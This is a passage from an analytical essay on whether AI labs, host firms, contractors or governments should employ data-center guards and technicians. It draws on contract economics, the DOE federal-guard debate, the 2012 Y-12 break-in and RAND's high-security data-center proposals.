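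### What a contract can't specify

Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether to run a service or pay a company to run it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny built an economic model of that choice in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) and applied it to prisons.

A prison contract can specify the number of meals, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard should or shouldn't use force. The prison's manager can work on cutting costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat, or on improving quality. The government can see the results but can't prove them in court, so it can't write them into an enforceable contract. The outcome then depends on who controls the prison in situations the contract doesn't cover. A contractor in control can cut costs without the government's permission, which a public employee would need for any change.

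Let *e* be the effort that goes into cutting costs, *c* the money saved and *b* the resulting loss of quality. Let *i* be the effort that goes into improvements and *v* their value after expenses. All five are in dollars, and each side gets half of whatever they have to negotiate over. The three parties then gain:

- Society: *c* − *b* + *v* − *e* − *i*
- A contractor: *c* + ½*v* − *e* − *i*
- A public employee: ½*λ*(*c* − *b* + *v*) − *e* − *i*

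Here *λ* is the share of the benefits that the government would lose if it replaced the employee. The contractor ignores the loss of quality, *b*, because it does not appear in his line.

For example, a guard company could save $100,000 a year by dropping a night patrol that its contract doesn't mention. Rearranging the shifts would take $60,000 worth of effort, and the weaker security would cost the client $90,000. The company would make the change because it gains $40,000, although it and the client together would be $50,000 worse off. A manager on the client's payroll would get at most half of the $10,000 left after subtracting the client's loss from the savings, which is too little to justify the effort.

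Contractors also have more reason to improve a service. If a better way of checking deliveries is worth $100,000 and takes $40,000 worth of effort to devise, a contractor can bargain for $50,000 and gain $10,000. An employee with a *λ* of one half gets only $25,000, which is less than the effort is worth. In-house work is therefore better where cutting costs does a lot of damage and there is little room for improvement. Hart and colleagues thought prisons probably fit that description.

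Guarding a data center seems to fit it too:

1. The client can specify how many guards stand at the gate, for how many hours and with how much training.
2. It can't specify how alert they are at four in the morning, or whether they would question a manager about an unlisted delivery.
3. The guard company can save money by hiring people who will do the minimum.
4. The client may not find out until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then.

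Work in the data hall is easier to verify because a lab can check a vendor's repairs against the servers' own records. A vendor can more easily skimp on work that leaves no reliable record, such as destroying old drives or training technicians to question odd requests.

The evidence from prisons is suggestive but limited. Private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. In a comparison of three Tennessee prisons over 15 months, the private one reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public ones. It also reported 30 uses of force, against four and six, though the state thought reporting practices might differ. At a private detention center in New Jersey, the operator had hired guards who had previously watched warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, they ran away and called the police from a pay phone. But the legal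 scholar Alexander Volokh found that comparative studies gave reason to be "cautiously pleased" with private prisons.

The analogy with prisons fails when the question is whether a lab's leaders are abusing their power. The basic model assumes that the client wants what society wants, but here the client is the one under suspicion. The public would benefit from a guard who logs the chief executive's late-night visitors, but a chief executive with something to hide would pay to avoid one. If the lab employed its guards directly, that executive would control everything the guards' rules leave open.

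Hart and colleagues also consider self-interested politicians. A corrupt politician privatizes too much because he can collect a larger bribe from a buyer than from a would-be prison warden, while one who needs the support of public-sector unions privatizes too little. Neither politician chooses guards for their obedience, so the model doesn't directly apply to a leader who does.

The contractor in the model also controls the building, so it resembles a host firm such as Oracle much more than a guard company. A guard company controls only its own guards, and the host can replace it.

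### The debate over federal guards

The closest real comparison comes from US nuclear-weapons sites. After the Pantex strike, GAO compared two options for the Department of Energy, which could improve the contracts covering more than 2,000 contractor guards at six sites or make the guards federal employees. GAO judged both options by five criteria that officials, contractors and unions had been using.

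| Criterion | Contractor guards | Federal guards |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Managers can hire and dismiss faster | Early retirement could keep the force young |
| Consistency between sites | Training and equipment varied | Probably easier to standardize |
| Oversight | The department works through contractors | More direct control, but perhaps slower support for each site |
| Strikes | Legal once a labor agreement expires | Illegal |
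| Cost | Already high and rising | Impossible to estimate reliably |

GAO found neither direct employment nor contracting clearly better and thought either could work if managed well. It also warned that people often compared the best version of one with the worst version of the other. For example, contractors could standardize their equipment too, and a contract could provide for early retirement.

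The cost of using federal guards was uncertain because officials had not settled basic questions such as how much overtime the guards would work, and overtime could make up about half of their pay. The Department of Energy rejected the federal option in January 2009, expecting an expensive transition and little or no gain in security. It told the Senate in testimony that standardizing the contractor forces would bring most of the same benefits.

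The guards had a lot to lose by becoming federal employees. A coalition of their unions wanted federal jobs for the retirement benefits, but Congress would have had to pass a law to provide those benefits. Even then, the usual maximum hiring age of 37 could have excluded older guards. Under existing law, most would probably have earned less and would have had to apply for their own jobs, with veterans getting preference. Reaching the top of a federal pay grade could take 18 years, while most contractor guards reached top pay in three or less. Data-center technicians who campaign for jobs at a lab might first want to find out who would be hired.

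Supporters of federal guards also had a moral argument. POGO (2007) quotes a 2004 memo in which two senior officials held that a country should fully support the people it asks to kill or die. Few data-center guards are asked to do either, but some might argue that anyone who protects something so dangerous should answer to the public.

That argument supports public employment but not employment by a lab, because a federal guard works for an elected government, while a guard on a lab's payroll works for the lab's chief executive. None of the five criteria covered whether guards would refuse or report an improper order. By that measure, the ban on strikes is a drawback, since it would take away the guards' strongest lawful means of pressure.

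### The break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the building that holds its bomb-grade uranium. They splashed blood on the building, painted slogans on it and hammered on the wall. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards at Y-12 under one government contract, and B&W Y-12 ran the plant, including its cameras and alarms, under another. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) concluded that splitting security between them had divided accountability and apparently led to conflicting priorities. A camera covering the break-in point had been out of service for about six months, and guards often learned that equipment was broken only when they tried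 to use it.

People had reported many of the problems. WSI had raised many concerns about a new security system and recommended delaying parts of it, but a project manager at the plant operator put many of those concerns off as later improvements. Contractors and government officials received a list of faulty equipment every day, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. Government officials said they could no longer intervene as long as the contractor had identified a fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. The local office's reports on security were favorable because they relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

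WSI had also dropped nightly patrols inside the plant. That looks like the cost-cutting in the economic model, but the government, as the client, shared the blame because it had told the site to plan for a smaller security budget. A month after the break-in, an inspector testing the guards found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in a WSI officer's patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Even a test that the client writes may not reveal a contractor's quality if the contractor sees the questions first.

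The government moved the guards into the plant operator's contract. When it invited bids for a new operator, it barred the winner from subcontracting the guard work. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 09* reported that officials had planned a similar merger a year earlier but dropped it under pressure from WSI. According to POGO's *Experts Recommend Federalizing Guard Forces at DOE Nuclear Weapons Facilities*, outside experts also revived the idea of federal guards, though one of them, the former nuclear regulator Richard Meserve, thought the change might be unwarranted.

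WSI, which had more than 500 guards at the plant, lost its contract. Kirk Garland, the first guard to reach the activists, lost his job after 30 years at nuclear sites. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* calls him the one guard who did his job, but the inspector general found that he had not drawn his weapon or secured the area. He may have performed badly, but he had no part in the decisions to leave a camera broken for six months.

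Y-12 weakens the argument that having several employers makes exposure more likely because no single manager can suppress every report. WSI's managers raised objections, but the plant operator set many of them aside. A lab's technicians, mechanics and guards could each report something odd to a different company and likewise have their reports set aside, unless an outside body received all the reports and had the authority to act on them.

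Giving one company the contracts for both the gate and the cameras probably helps against intruders, because the company can send a guard when it knows a camera is broken. It may not help against the lab's own leaders, because an executive who wanted an unrecorded delivery would need the cooperation of only that company.

### The security case for fewer people

Security specialists would rather have very few people on site, whoever employs them. In 2024 RAND advised AI companies to reduce the number of people with authorized access to model weights. Suppose each person on site has a 0.1% chance of working for a foreign spy service. The chance that at least one does is then 39% with 500 people and 5% with 50. For the same reason, a larger staff is more likely to include someone who would expose an abuse, so any cut that keeps out spies also removes potential whistleblowers.

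RAND's report defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposes data centers that the government would own and public-private partnerships would operate, much like the national laboratories. Only vetted people needed for the operation could enter. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites for running finished models, with fixed software and restricted physical access, and says companies could build them with existing technology.

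The most detailed plan for site staff comes from a task force whose contributors include security chiefs at OpenAI and Fluidstack and the deputy security chief at Anthropic. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sort staff into five levels of clearance. Only people at the top level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. An escort would stay with a vendor's technician the whole time and record what she did. One of the main intended users is a lab close to fully automating its research, so if labs adopted the standard, they would restrict access to the machines at about the time they stopped needing human researchers.

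A small, carefully vetted staff may also be more obedient. Under the draft standard, the lab's chief security officer or a site security manager would certify the protected areas, and both would normally answer to the lab's leaders. The federal guidance it builds on lists "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with coworkers as possible warning signs of an insider threat. A technician who keeps arguing with her supervisor about unrecorded servers would show both. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also expect limits on travel and communication at the highest security levels, which could make it harder for staff to meet a journalist or a lawyer.

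No study seems to have tested whether vetting makes people more obedient. Martin and Mercer note that many personnel-security practices have little evidence behind them, and Edward Snowden had passed government vetting. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private companies can vet people well enough to keep out a determined state.

A small staff could also be a better check if its members understood more. In the earlier invented figures, 200 operators had a 2% chance of exposing an abuse, so 40 would have a 0.4% chance. If those 40 were ten times as likely to understand what they saw, the chance would rise to 4%, twice that of the larger group. But if vetting also made them five times less likely to tell anyone, it would fall to 0.8%. The result depends on whether the lab chooses people for their judgment or their discretion, and on how much it tells them. Brass-Gershovich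 and colleagues recommend dividing up information so that fewer people know all of it, which keeps secrets safer but makes the staff less able to recognize an abuse.

An outside body could reduce this danger by granting and withdrawing clearances, with a right of appeal. Leaders could still ask for a technician's removal, but they would have to give a reason to someone who didn't work for them. Nevo would have government agencies develop the screening process, which could be a step in that direction. But if officials also decided individual cases, they could use clearances to pressure a lab that had displeased them.

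### Jobs at the host firm

Fluidstack's plan to turn some of its contractors into permanent staff is a compromise between contract work and direct employment by the labs. Fluidstack would employ these workers, and its managers would set the criteria for conversion. A technician who hopes to be chosen has a strong reason not to complain. Once she is permanent, she has more security, and the lab's leaders still can't dismiss her.

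For technicians and mechanics, permanent jobs at the host firm are probably better than jobs at the lab. A lab can provide most of the benefits of direct employment without hiring them, by briefing the host's staff and protecting their pay in its contract with the host. It is much harder for a lab to hire a technician and then give up its power over her career. The case for separate employment may be strongest for guards, because they control what enters the building and who sees it.

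Companies such as Google that run their own data centers would need a different safeguard. Hart and colleagues describe a 1990 contract for a private prison in Tennessee that required three permanent on-site government employees. One was a contract monitor, and their duties included reviewing prisoner discipline reports. A monitor at a data center could review every case in which a worker lost badge access, whoever the employer was. The monitor would also need superiors who will act on the reports. At the New Jersey detention center, the operator broke the contract's training requirements and the government did not respond in time.
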